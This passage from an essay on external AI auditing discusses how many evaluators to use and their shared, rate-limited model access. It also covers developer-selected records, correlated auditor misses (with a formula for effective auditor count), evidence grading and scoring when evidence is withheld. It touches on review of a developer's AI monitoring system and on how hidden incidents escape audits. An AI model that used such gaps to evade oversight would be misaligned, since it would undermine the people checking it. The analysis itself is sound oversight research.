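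More recent models of AI auditing also don't study dependence on the developer together with the number of auditors. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes a game between one AI operator and one auditor over whether the operator has properly made a model forget particular data. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues simulate six developers, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 groups of consumers, but only one evaluator. They present their simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions.

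*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators, who can investigate developers or check whether regulators are doing their job. Journalists without official access don't risk losing it when they publish, so they are useful alongside evaluators, who know more but could lose their access.

### Access that evaluators use up

A new evaluator at an AI developer may leave less access for the others, whereas a new household in a village helps pay for the guard. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share one rate-limited connection to a model. They quickly reach the limit and can't complete large or thorough tests before the model's release.

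The connection therefore resembles a common-pool resource, with the evaluators as the woodcutters. Suppose the connection can handle 100,000 questions before release and a thorough test takes 40,000. Two evaluators could each complete a test, but five with equal shares would get only 20,000 questions each, and none could finish. The five would do better to agree on one or two tests and share the answers, if their contracts allowed it.

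But the developer sets the limit on the connection and could raise it, whereas nature limits how much wood a forest can grow. Other limits are harder to remove. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers from METR and Redwood who examined its monitoring system, and accompanying more teams takes more staff time. Each team also adds a risk of leaks. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking something important, hosting five teams instead of one raises the risk from 2 to nearly 10 per cent. So even a developer with nothing to hide has reason to limit the number of teams.

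Evaluators competing for a few places may offer concessions, such as asking for fewer records or avoiding questions the developer dislikes. This would be another form of the leniency that competition produced among New York's garages. Some concessions are sensible. Buck classifies METR's Frontier Risk Report as deliberately hard to use for comparing developers, and argues that easy comparisons can give companies more to lose by sharing private information. Readers of such a report learn more about the industry's risks but less about which company is responsible for them.

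Outside money can relieve part of the shortage. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that more data or computing power may make important audits possible even when a company resists giving access to its model. For example, an evaluator could run many more tests on a public version. But it would still need internal records to find out how the company responded to a warning from its own staff.

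### Seeing only what the developer selects

Suppose that a developer's selected records cover 70 per cent of its safety incidents and that each evaluator notices half of the incidents in the records it reads. One evaluator then finds 35 per cent of all incidents, and five working independently find 68 per cent. Adding more evaluators cannot raise the share above 70 per cent. If evaluators could choose freely from all the records and were just as careful, two of them would find 75 per cent. The real gap could be wider, because a developer might leave out the incidents that would embarrass it most.

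Evaluators can also miss the same things for other reasons, such as using the same AI model to read the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from survey statistics to measure how much this matters. If ρ is the correlation between auditors' misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then n auditors are worth only

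n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, five auditors are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families of models provided roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

The argument was developed for AI auditors that share a model or other software, but the formula applies equally to people who overlook the same faults because they read the same records. Nobody has published a value of ρ for OpenAI's evaluators. The formula is less relevant to these evaluators because they have separate assignments, and it assumes that auditors are looking for the same faults.

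Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor shares components with the system it audits, and how hard the evidence is to tamper with. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Logs that the developer controls get only 1 for evidence, so an audit that relies on them can't score above 1 overall, even if a regulator chose and paid ten auditors who each read every page.

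Authentic evidence can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation was completed, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. With such a statement, if it were true, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have learned sooner how many transcripts they were missing.

Evaluators can avoid some of this selection by producing new evidence. Buck distinguishes analysing existing evidence from generating facts, for instance by testing a model or trying to break through a company's security. A new test can reveal a fault that the developer didn't know about and so could not have hidden. But Buck expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter once AI becomes most dangerous, with companies reporting the rest. Most evaluators of a company would then be relying on the same account, provided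 by the company itself.

Evaluators could instead discourage developers from withholding evidence by giving them a bad score wherever the evaluators couldn't check. Buck sees problems both with this and with scoring on a best guess. If evaluators make their best guess about what they can't see, a company with unusually bad practices gains by hiding them. If they assume the worst, the company can tell its staff that the evaluators don't know what they are talking about. When AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, marked Google down for disclosing little about its security, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible. An evaluator could publish two scores, one for its best guess and one for what the evidence proves, so readers could see how much of the assessment rests on trust.
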